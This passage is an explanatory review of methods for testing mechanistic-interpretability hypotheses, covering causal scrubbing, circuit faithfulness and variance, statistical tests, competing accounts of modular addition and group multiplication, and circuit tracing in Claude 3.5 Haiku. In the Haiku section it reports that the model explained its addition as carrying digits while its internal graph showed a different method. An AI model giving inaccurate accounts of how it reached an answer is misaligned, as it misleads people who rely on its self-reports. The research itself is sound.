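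Redwood Research also tested induction heads, which help a language model continue text that repeats something earlier. A simple account of these heads recovered 35% of the loss in a two-layer model, and a revised account recovered 86%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, later wrote that such negative results were the work's main contribution. Shlegeris thinks that few researchers adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad, and that they look bad because they are unimpressive.

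### Wrong hypotheses that score well

A low score is good evidence against a hypothesis, but a high score is weaker evidence for it. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests causal scrubbing on small artificial programs whose workings are known. One program adds four digits in a fixed order, and the post compares 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. The correct order gave no loss, and neither did swapping the first two digits, which leaves the partial sums unchanged. The loss rose with the number of wrong partial sums. Causal scrubbing can therefore detect errors in the order of operations, such as a wrong order for combining an adder's digit pairs, if the hypothesis assigns the partial results to nodes.

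It can fail when errors cancel. Another program adds a list of numbers but always gives a total that is 2 too high. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1, and a false hypothesis treats it as irrelevant. Scrubbing replaces that number with one from a random list:

| Effect of the swap | Share of cases | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 2 |
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 4 |

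The average error is still 2. Shuffling the labels gives an average error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 100% of the loss. The post recommends checking the loss on individual inputs, which would expose the problem.

If an adder makes no mistakes, its loss is zero and swaps can only raise it, so errors cannot cancel. For a network that does make mistakes, a researcher can compare the scrubbed answers with the network's original answers instead of the correct ones. Redwood Research considered comparing full outputs but preferred average loss, because comparing full outputs would require a hypothesis to explain any random noise in the network's behaviour. This concern is reasonable for a language model's probabilities, but less so for an adder's digits.

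Vague hypotheses also score well, because they permit few swaps. A hypothesis that treats the whole adder as a single node scores 100%, so scores are comparable only between hypotheses at a similar level of detail.

Adding detail to a hypothesis should lower its score or leave it unchanged, but in the bracket study it once raised the score from 77% to 84%. Redwood Research had taken the parts of the third head's input from separate sequences, and mixing the sequences diluted signs of imbalance that a single sequence would have supplied. Redwood did not accept the gain, because the same hypothesis also permits taking all the parts from one sequence, which gives 77%. Redwood suggests letting an adversary refine the hypothesis in whatever way changes the result most.

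### What an average hides

A hypothesis can meet a pass mark such as 90% and still fail on a whole class of inputs. Suppose a hypothesis about the hundreds digit ignores cascades and proposes A2 = (SA<sub>2</sub> + SC<sub>1</sub>) mod 10, and the researcher swaps as one unit everything that delivers the carry to A2.

The tens pair produces no carry of its own in 55% of questions, and the hypothesis treats these as interchangeable. But in 8.2% of them, a carry from the units passes through a tens pair that sums to 9. The swapped carry is wrong when only one of the two questions has such a carry, which happens in 0.55 × 2 × 0.082 × 0.918 = 8.3% of all questions. The loss recovered is (0.9 − 0.083) / 0.9 = 91%, but A2 is still wrong 92% of the time when a carry passes through the tens pair.

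### The score depends on the ablation

Scores for circuits have a further problem, which is that researchers measure them in different ways. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that define an ablation:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Layers, heads and MLP layers, or neurons |
| What to replace | A node's whole output, one connection, or a complete path from input to output |
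| Replacement value | Zero, an average, a value from another input, or random noise |
| Positions | All tokens or only some |
| Direction | Corrupt a normal run or restore a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit or everything outside it |

The paper compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same six choices, and that seemingly insignificant changes often alter the score considerably. One example is direction, meaning whether the researcher restores the circuit or corrupts what is outside it. When a circuit's nodes are restored in a corrupted run, the restored information can also travel through connections outside the circuit. Corrupting all of those connections blocks these routes, so it is a stricter test.

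*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports that two settings of an automated search selected the same six connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on the "Mary" or "John" task. This circuit disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts when the replacement values came from altered prompts, and on 82% when they were averages for each position. Since the circuit was the same, the difference presumably comes from the replacement values.

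A score therefore depends on both the circuit and the method used to test it. The paper on faithfulness metrics also argues that the ablation partly defines the task. If the corrupted prompts keep the sentence and change only the names, the circuit has to determine which name comes next, but not that the next word is a name.

### Circuits that change with the data

Méloux and colleagues also tested whether repeating a search finds the same circuit. For each task, they bootstrapped 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original set with replacement, then repeated the search on each. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections.

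Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On a task about which years can follow a given year, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the Llama model. The circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Their error rates were 0.20 and 0.19, so the score did not show that the circuits were different.

Some of this variation exists before any search begins. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection on each prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With the fast approximations that most searches use, the standard deviation was larger than the average effect. Variation in the exact effects isn't necessarily an error. The adder's head for the units carry affects A5 in only one random question in 10,000, so its measured effect on A5 will depend heavily on which questions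 are in the sample.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate these causes. Their improved search method substantially reduces the variation between samples. Rewording the prompts changes the circuit because different sentence templates tend to activate different circuits in the model. Wu et al. consider large differences in score between prompts mostly harmless, since extremely poor scores often result from how the score is defined. For example, a score that divides by the model's preference for the right name will be enormous on any prompt where that preference is close to zero.

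Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They describe the figure as tentative. The overlap measure counts all connections equally, so a circuit could fail the test even if its core connections stay the same and only peripheral ones vary.

### Testing a circuit against a null hypothesis

A statistical test checks whether the data would be surprising if a null hypothesis were true. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents five such tests for circuits.

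| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejection means |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of inputs | The circuit and model perform differently |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Something relevant lies outside the circuit |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing a randomly added one, in over 90% of comparisons | The connection is unnecessary |
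| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits | The circuit is better than chance |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | The circuit matters more than chance |

Shi and colleagues applied the first three tests to six circuits. Two were in networks that a compiler had built from known programs, and both passed every test. The other four came from trained models. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The circuits for the "Mary" or "John" task and the task about years passed none of the tests. They could remove about 20% of the connections from the "Mary" or "John" circuit and about 50% from the years circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

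All four circuits from trained models did much better on sufficiency. To pass at the 5% significance level, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of 100 random circuits. The "Mary" or "John" circuit passed even when the random circuits had 90% as many connections as the whole model.

A circuit passes the first three tests if they don't reject it, and tests on little data rarely reject anything, so small studies favour the circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that was far better than the model on half the inputs and far worse on the other half would pass.

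In the partial necessity test, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone for two of the circuits. This happened when the removed activations were replaced with values from altered prompts, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

### Checking the score while the test runs

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. In practice, people check the score after 100 tests, then after 500, and stop when it looks convincing. Each additional check makes it more likely that they will stop at a score that looks convincing only by chance.

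Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies confidence sequences to this problem. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every test, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true average, so the researcher can stop at any time. For scores between 0 and 1, n tests and an error probability δ, the simplest margins are:

- **Number of tests fixed in advance:** √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)
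- **Checking at any time:** √(ln(2/δ<sub>n</sub>) / 2n), where δ<sub>n</sub> = 6δ / (π²n²)

The values of δ<sub>n</sub> add up to δ over all possible n, so the total risk of error stays at 5%. With 2,000 tests, the first margin is 0.030 and the second is 0.070.

A method based on betting usually gives much tighter bounds. For each candidate average m, the researcher starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(B − m) after each observed score B. The stake λ depends only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore reject every m for which the capital reaches 20. When the scores vary little, the researcher needs few of them to reject a wrong m.

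Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the "Mary" or "John" task by restoring their activations in a corrupted run. The betting method needed 102 tests to establish that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the model's preference, while the simple method needed 1,875. But a three-head circuit reached the same standard after 110 tests, with an estimated recovery of 0.964, compared with 0.972 for the 13-head circuit. A circuit can therefore get a high, precise score while leaving out most of the heads.

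The result also depends on how severe the swaps are. For a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Asiaee tested a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 hidden units. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to establish at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%.

Asiaee's method also lets the researcher oversample interventions they suspect will fail, and gives each of those results a smaller weight to compensate. The same weighting would work for rare questions. If 30% of an adder's test questions were full cascades, 10,000 questions would include about 3,000 of them instead of an expected 0.45, and the weighted average would still describe random questions. The cascades would still need their own score. In Asiaee's two comparisons, adaptive sampling typically took more tests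 than ordinary sampling to reach a conclusion, but neither comparison involved failures this rare.

Reporting the best of many tested parts requires a further correction. The simplest is to divide the error probability by the number of parts tested. For the adder's 144 nodes, each interval would need a confidence level of about 99.97% to keep the overall level at 95%.

### What to report

A score is hard to interpret without its baseline, the type of ablation, the range of inputs, the result for the worst class, and an interval. The table gives these for the hypothesis that ignores cascades, assuming that 2,000 random questions gave exactly the calculated error rates.

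| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A2 = (SA<sub>2</sub> + SC<sub>1</sub>) mod 10, with everything that delivers the carry treated as one unit |
| Baseline | 0% is shuffled answers (A2 wrong on 90% of questions), and 100% is the untouched network (never wrong) |
| Ablation | Values from random questions with the same SC<sub>1</sub> |
| Input range | All pairs of five-digit numbers, equally likely |
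| Loss recovered | 91% |
| 95% interval | 87% to 94% if the researcher chose 2,000 in advance, or 83% to 99% with the simple method for checking at any time |
| Worst class | A carry passes through the tens pair: about 90 questions, with A2 wrong on 92% (interval 78% to 100%) |

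## Choosing between hypotheses that pass the same tests

Two hypotheses about a network can both pass every test a researcher has run. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues study how often this happens. They call an explanation identifiable if no other explanation passes the same tests. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. They trained networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search for explanations, and very rarely found exactly one.

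### Counting the explanations of a small network

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, the two-bit function from the 2026 experiment described earlier. They searched the network in two ways.

In one search that began with circuits, researchers listed every possible circuit, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that the neurons in each circuit could be computing. A neuron can fit more than one gate. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two input bits, which is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

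The other search began with algorithms. There are 56 ways to write XOR as a formula of limited depth using AND, OR and NOT, and the researchers tried two of them:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

They assigned the intermediate values of each formula to groups of neurons in every way they could, swapped those values between inputs, and checked whether the network and the formula still agreed. Both formulas had assignments that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

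The searches found four kinds of non-uniqueness: several circuits reproduced the behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the network under swaps, and a single algorithm matched it in several places.

The circuit results are easier to discount. Running a circuit alone shows that it can compute XOR, but not that the intact network relies on it, and ablation might rule out many of the 85 circuits. The 159 assignments are more worrying because they passed swaps inside the whole network. Still, XOR has only four basic inputs, so there are few distinct swaps that could rule an assignment out.

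As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

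### When the mapping can be anything

Those searches used simple rules to translate activations into values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of almost any network.

In the kind of test they study, a researcher rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, swaps some of the coordinates between two inputs, and converts the result back. DAS, the search method discussed earlier, permits only rotations and similar linear changes. Sutter and colleagues permit any reversible function. Their proof assumes that:

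- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input
- some setting of each layer can produce any desired output
- the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers
- the network solves the task

Under these conditions, the translation can in effect identify the inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce activations that make the network output that answer. The translation then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

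This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues compared Pythia language models on the "Mary" or "John" task with an algorithm that first determines which of the two names the text repeats. When they used an eight-layer network as the translation, the algorithm matched the 410-million-parameter model almost perfectly throughout training and even before it, when the weights were random. The model couldn't do the task at that point, and started to learn it only around step 3,000.

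Restricting the translation to linear functions restores much of the test's value. The linear version approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's performance. But Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't justify this restriction on principle. Other researchers have found features that networks store non-linearly, which a linear search could miss. The linear version also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that it too can learn part of the task.

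Another check is to test on new data. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the complex translation scored poorly on the test sentences, apparently because it relied on information about particular names rather than on a general variable. Running the same search on an untrained network, a control suggested earlier for the adders, would also help.

The experiments did not achieve everything the theorem allows. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that begins by copying the first input, and none of the translations they tried scored much above 50%. They suspect the translations were not powerful enough. The objection also doesn't apply to most of the patches on the adders, because researchers replaced a node's whole output and had no translation to train.

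### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. Hours on a clock work this way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Such networks often represent the numbers as points around a circle, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that describe this arrangement. The dispute is about what the network does with the points for the two numbers it is adding.

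In the "clock" account, the network adds the angles of the two numbers. On a 12-hour dial each hour is 30°, so 10 + 3 becomes 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

In the "pizza" account, the network finds the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre of the circle to the edge. Every other pair that adds to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, at either 15° or 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°. The network therefore only needs to find which line the midpoint is nearest, like finding which slice of pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

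This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks reduce the problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

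For inputs a and b, each account predicts a score for every possible answer c. The constant w determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a + b − c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas give the right answer the highest score. The pizza formula also multiplies the score by the distance from the circle's centre to the midpoint of a and b, so a network using it should be less confident when a and b are nearly opposite each other.

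Zhong and colleagues compared a transformer whose attention was fixed and uniform with one that learned its attention in the usual way.

| Measurement | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity: how similarly small changes to the two inputs affect a score | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance: variation in the right answer's score among pairs the same distance apart, divided by its variation among all pairs | 0.17 | 0.85 |
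| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The fixed-attention network fits the pizza account in every row. The clock has to multiply the two inputs, so it should respond differently to changes in each, and its score shouldn't depend on the distance between the inputs. After the fixed-attention network was reduced to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

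Neither of the first two measurements directly measures an intermediate step. Distance irrelevance uses only the network's scores, so the two networks' outputs do differ if we compare scores and not only chosen answers. Removing circles is a more direct test of the mechanism. With one circle left, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain distances between a and b, as the pizza account predicts. The other network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

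### Attempts to unify the two accounts

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two ways of implementing the same algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

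That exact method doesn't work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose an approximate version in which each neuron responds to a group of numbers close together on one of the circles. Each circle narrows down the answer, and together they determine it. Across a wide range of training settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves of the predicted form did not reduce accuracy. The number of circles also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts.

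This account is less detailed, so it can be true without settling the earlier dispute. It isn't enough on its own to predict whether a network with one circle left will fail at particular distances. McCracken and colleagues arrived at it by loosening their first hypothesis. They had expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has suitable factors, but found that the networks often used other circles too.

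Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded the two networks from the 2023 paper and applied PCA to groups of first-layer neurons. Under the clock account, all pairs with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle. Both networks instead produced a filled disc, as the pizza account predicts, and two directions explained more than 99% of the variation.

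The result is good evidence that the first layers are alike, but calling them "the same algorithm" overstates the similarity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also compared many trained networks using gradient symmetricity. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the fixed-attention and learned-attention networks were 0.78 apart. Each was 1.24 to 1.35 from a third design that keeps the two inputs separate, so 0.78 is not a small difference. They found that a few neurons in the learned-attention networks contain a clock-like term. The clock may therefore be a poor description of the whole network but still describe part of it.

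Both accounts also leave out many networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves.

### Three explanations of group multiplication

The second dispute concerns networks that combine permutations. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and applying two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as a single one. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single one equivalent to applying both in order. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and is tested on the other 8,640 to see whether it has learned the rule.

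Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks with representation theory, which represents each permutation as a matrix. Multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices and checks the product against every possible answer. They used ablations to support this explanation.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. It found neurons that respond to cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a property, such as moving object 1 to position 5.

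For example, a neuron may help determine whether two permutations together move object 1 to position 5. The first permutation moves the object to an intermediate position, and the second moves one of the intermediate positions to position 5. The answer is yes only if these intermediate positions are the same. The neuron assigns the five intermediate positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one permutation, and the same values with opposite signs for the other. The two values sum to 0 exactly when the positions match. The neuron outputs 0 for any negative sum, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect the remaining mismatches. The answers for all 25 combinations of object and position together identify the permutation.

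Stander and colleagues had to work hard to find out why the two explanations differed. They concluded that even for this simple task it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both papers described individual neurons correctly, but neither fully explained how the neurons work together. The matrices from the first account rearrange a small set of vectors (in the main example, five vectors evenly spaced in four dimensions) among themselves. The network needs at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. Wu and colleagues also proved that a neuron's input weights fit this description if and only if they have both properties found earlier.

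Their account explains a puzzling result from the first paper, that networks learn one type of matrix much more often than another with the same number of dimensions. The more common type needs a set of only five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network is. Their program receives the network's weights and an explanation, and works as follows:

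1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, calculate a minimum for how far the idealized network's score for the right answer exceeds its other scores.
3. Calculate a maximum for how much the real network's scores could differ from this.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the possible difference in step 3. The real network must get these right.

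A false explanation can make the guarantee weaker or useless, but not false, because step 3 accounts for every way the real network differs from the explanation.

Anyone can get a perfect guarantee by trying every input, which requires no explanation. A useful explanation should therefore give a strong guarantee in less time. The explanation based on sets of vectors saves time because its idealized network is so symmetrical that a single run is enough to check it. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and obtained these averages:

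| Basis of the proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not given |
| Sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

They report that neither of the earlier explanations gave a useful guarantee by itself. Their own explanation gave a guarantee of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. In the failures, they found specific departures from their explanation, such as missing pairs of vectors. The 55 networks without these departures had an average guarantee of 91.7%, which accounts for the entire overall average of 50.4%. The method therefore distinguished the networks they understood from the rest.

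A weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is false, because it may result from choices made in turning the informal explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues accept that their version of the coset explanation may have been too pessimistic. A strong guarantee is better evidence, but it covers only accuracy. If a network makes mistakes, the guarantee would not show that the explanation predicts which mistakes it makes.

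A proof could avoid far more checking for the five-digit adder, which has ten billion questions. If each early head depends only on its own digit pair, as patching suggests, the proof could check 100 combinations for each of the five pairs. Each upper pair gives one of three values and the units pair gives one of two, so the proof could then check the 162 ways to combine them. The hard part would be bounding how far the real activations can differ from these ideal values.

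### Ways to choose

The most direct way to choose is to find an intervention for which the hypotheses predict different results. Reducing the networks to one circle distinguished the clock from the pizza. An intervention is a weak test if a wrong hypothesis would also pass it. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation could not describe, and still got results in the same direction as the original ones.

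Simplicity is less reliable. It did not single out one explanation of the XOR networks, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Which hypothesis is simpler also depends on what we count. The clock has the shorter formula, but the pizza needs only absolute values, which are easier for these networks to compute than products. For the adder, simplicity would have favoured Hypothesis 2, which the ablation results refuted.

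When two explanations both fit the data, one can still be better because it is simpler, more precise or broader, or because it explains facts it was not designed to explain. Philosophers call these qualities explanatory virtues. The approximate remainder theorem covers more cases but is less precise than the account based on sets of vectors, which specifies how the neurons combine and explains why networks use one type of matrix more often than others. Explaining that pattern should count for more in the account's favor than unifying two earlier papers, because people tend to like explanations that bring separate observations together, whether or not they are true, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes.

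Proofs are worth trying on small networks with a precisely defined task. For larger ones, how much remains to be settled may depend on the intended use. If the goal is only to predict an adder's mistakes, it may not matter which nodes produce them. Someone who wants to disable a behaviour, though, also has to find any backups, so finding one working circuit out of 85 is not enough.

### One explanation or any adequate one

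Some researchers may be content with any explanation that lets them predict and control the network. Physicists already accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues interpret part of the defence of DAS this way, because a direction that DAS finds can help change a model's answers even if the model does not normally use it.

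The case for requiring a unique explanation is that incompatible hypotheses describe different causes inside the same network. If one hypothesis is that a particular head computes a carry, and another is that a different head does, they predict different effects from ablation. At least one must be wrong, unless the network computes the carry twice, in which case both are incomplete. For researchers who want uniqueness, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a hypothesis to account for the parts of the network it leaves out as well as those it includes.

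"Any adequate explanation" is too weak a standard for completeness if "adequate" means only that the explanation predicts the answers, since all three hypotheses about the adder do that. But researchers can still report what the surviving hypotheses have in common before settling on a single explanation. For example, the competing accounts of modular addition agree that many networks arrange numbers in circles and combine several circles, so researchers can rely on this while they still disagree about the next step.

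Some hypotheses differ only in notation, such as Hypothesis 3 and the version of Hypothesis 1 in which one head holds both SC and SS. No intervention could distinguish them, so there is no need to choose between them.

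## Applying the tests to language models

Researchers can list every question the adder might receive and compare its answers with the correct ones. They can't do either for most of what a language model does, because nobody can list every text people might type or has a correct algorithm to start from for most tasks.

Several tests still work on language models because they compare the network only with itself. Researchers can ablate everything outside a circuit and measure how much of the behavior remains, swap internal values between inputs, and use a proposed mechanism to predict mistakes. But each result covers only the inputs they tried. A single attention head or MLP layer may also do many unrelated jobs, so researchers usually need to divide the network into smaller parts, and their choice of parts affects what the tests can find.

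### Two-digit addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". They first trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLP layers. The largest version has 30 million units, called features, and on average about 235 are active per token. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as a number that ends in 6.

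They then drew an attribution graph for the prompt. Its nodes include the active features, the prompt's tokens and the possible next tokens, and each connection shows how much one node contributes to another. In the graph for 36+59, the computation splits into parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum and leads to features for "about 92". Another handles the last digits with a lookup feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature leads to others for sums ending in 5. A third path has intermediate precision, and together the three paths produce 95.

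None of these steps is a carry. The numbers ending in 5 on either side of 92 are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. Choosing the closest number with the right last digit works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. If this description is right, the hard questions for Haiku are those where it estimates the size of the answer badly, and sorting the questions by carry cascade would not identify them.

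When Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method gives the right output, but the graph shows a different method.

The lookup features are needed because of a constraint on what one feature can compute. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" were active on both 1+4 and 2+3. The pairs 1+3 and 2+4 contain the same four contributions, so their combined total is the same as that of 1+4 and 2+3. At least one of them must therefore exceed the threshold too, and the feature would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6. This constraint rules out any hypothesis in which features compute the sum from the two numbers in one step, just as the adder's wiring ruled out some steps of its pseudo-code.

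Two-digit addition also allows an exhaustive check, since there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues plotted features' activity over all these pairs and found that they had mislabelled some of the features. They had labelled the lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a general feature for sums ending in 5, based on examples in ordinary text. Nobody can draw such a plot for the features involved in refusing a harmful request, so mistakes in labelling them would be much harder to notice.

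### What the interventions support

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed groups of features by setting them to the negative of their normal values.

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| The number ends in 6 | The last-digit path is suppressed, the size path mostly survives, and the answer is 98 |
| The number ends in 9 | The last-digit path is suppressed, the size path mostly survives, and the answer is 91 |
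| The rough size of either number | The size path is suppressed, and the last-digit path survives |
| Lookup for 6 and 9 | The model's predictions spread over a range of about 5 |

Each path is a control for the other, so this is good evidence that they are separate. The specific wrong answers are weaker evidence. The answer 98 ends in the same digit as 9+9, as if Haiku had added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, which ends in the same digit as 6+6, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers.

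The interventions are also a weaker test than they appear. The researchers held the attention patterns fixed, which nearly guarantees that suppressing a feature will have the predicted effect on the features it feeds directly, so only the effects on features further downstream are informative. The researchers also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

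Broader checks gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. In an 18-layer research model, the researchers made the same small changes in the real network and in the version that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew substantially over later layers, so a long chain of steps in a graph is less trustworthy than a short one.

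### Error terms and the two graph scores

The transcoder only approximates the MLP layers. For Haiku, the largest version had a normalized error of 21.7%. When the researchers replaced the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with its best transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

Each attribution graph includes an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's actual MLP output. Error nodes feed into other nodes but receive no input, so the graph does not explain where their values come from. These corrections make the graph's output always match the model's, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

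Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The calculation starts by taking the absolute value of every connection and rescaling the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its connections, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the answer. If A is the matrix of rescaled connections, the matrix of influences is:

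B = A + A<sup>2</sup> + A<sup>3</sup> + … = (I − A)<sup>−1</sup> − I

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of paths from the prompt's tokens to the answer that run entirely through features. It defines the completeness score as the fraction of each node's inputs that come from features or tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over the nodes and weighted by their influence.

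Here is a made-up graph with two features:

| Node | Influence on the answer | Input from features | Input from tokens | Input from error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Last-digit feature | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Size feature | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The replacement score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.64. The completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 0.81. Completeness is higher because it partly counts a path that starts at an error node and then runs through features.

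For one prompt in the 18-layer model, the scores were 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37.

The full graphs are too large to read, so researchers prune them and count the discarded nodes as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, a 236-node graph had a completeness score of 0.87, and the default 55-node version scored 0.70. The simplified diagrams that people usually see are even smaller. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score them, because the diagrams omit dull but necessary parts, such as the features that identify a prompt as a math problem. The short account of 36+59 above is a diagram of this kind, so it has no completeness score.

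The interpretability platform Neuronpedia uses a stricter version of the scores, which comes closer to measuring what a researcher has explained. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines these scores as giving credit only for features that the researcher has put into a group, so a feature that nobody has interpreted counts against the explanation.

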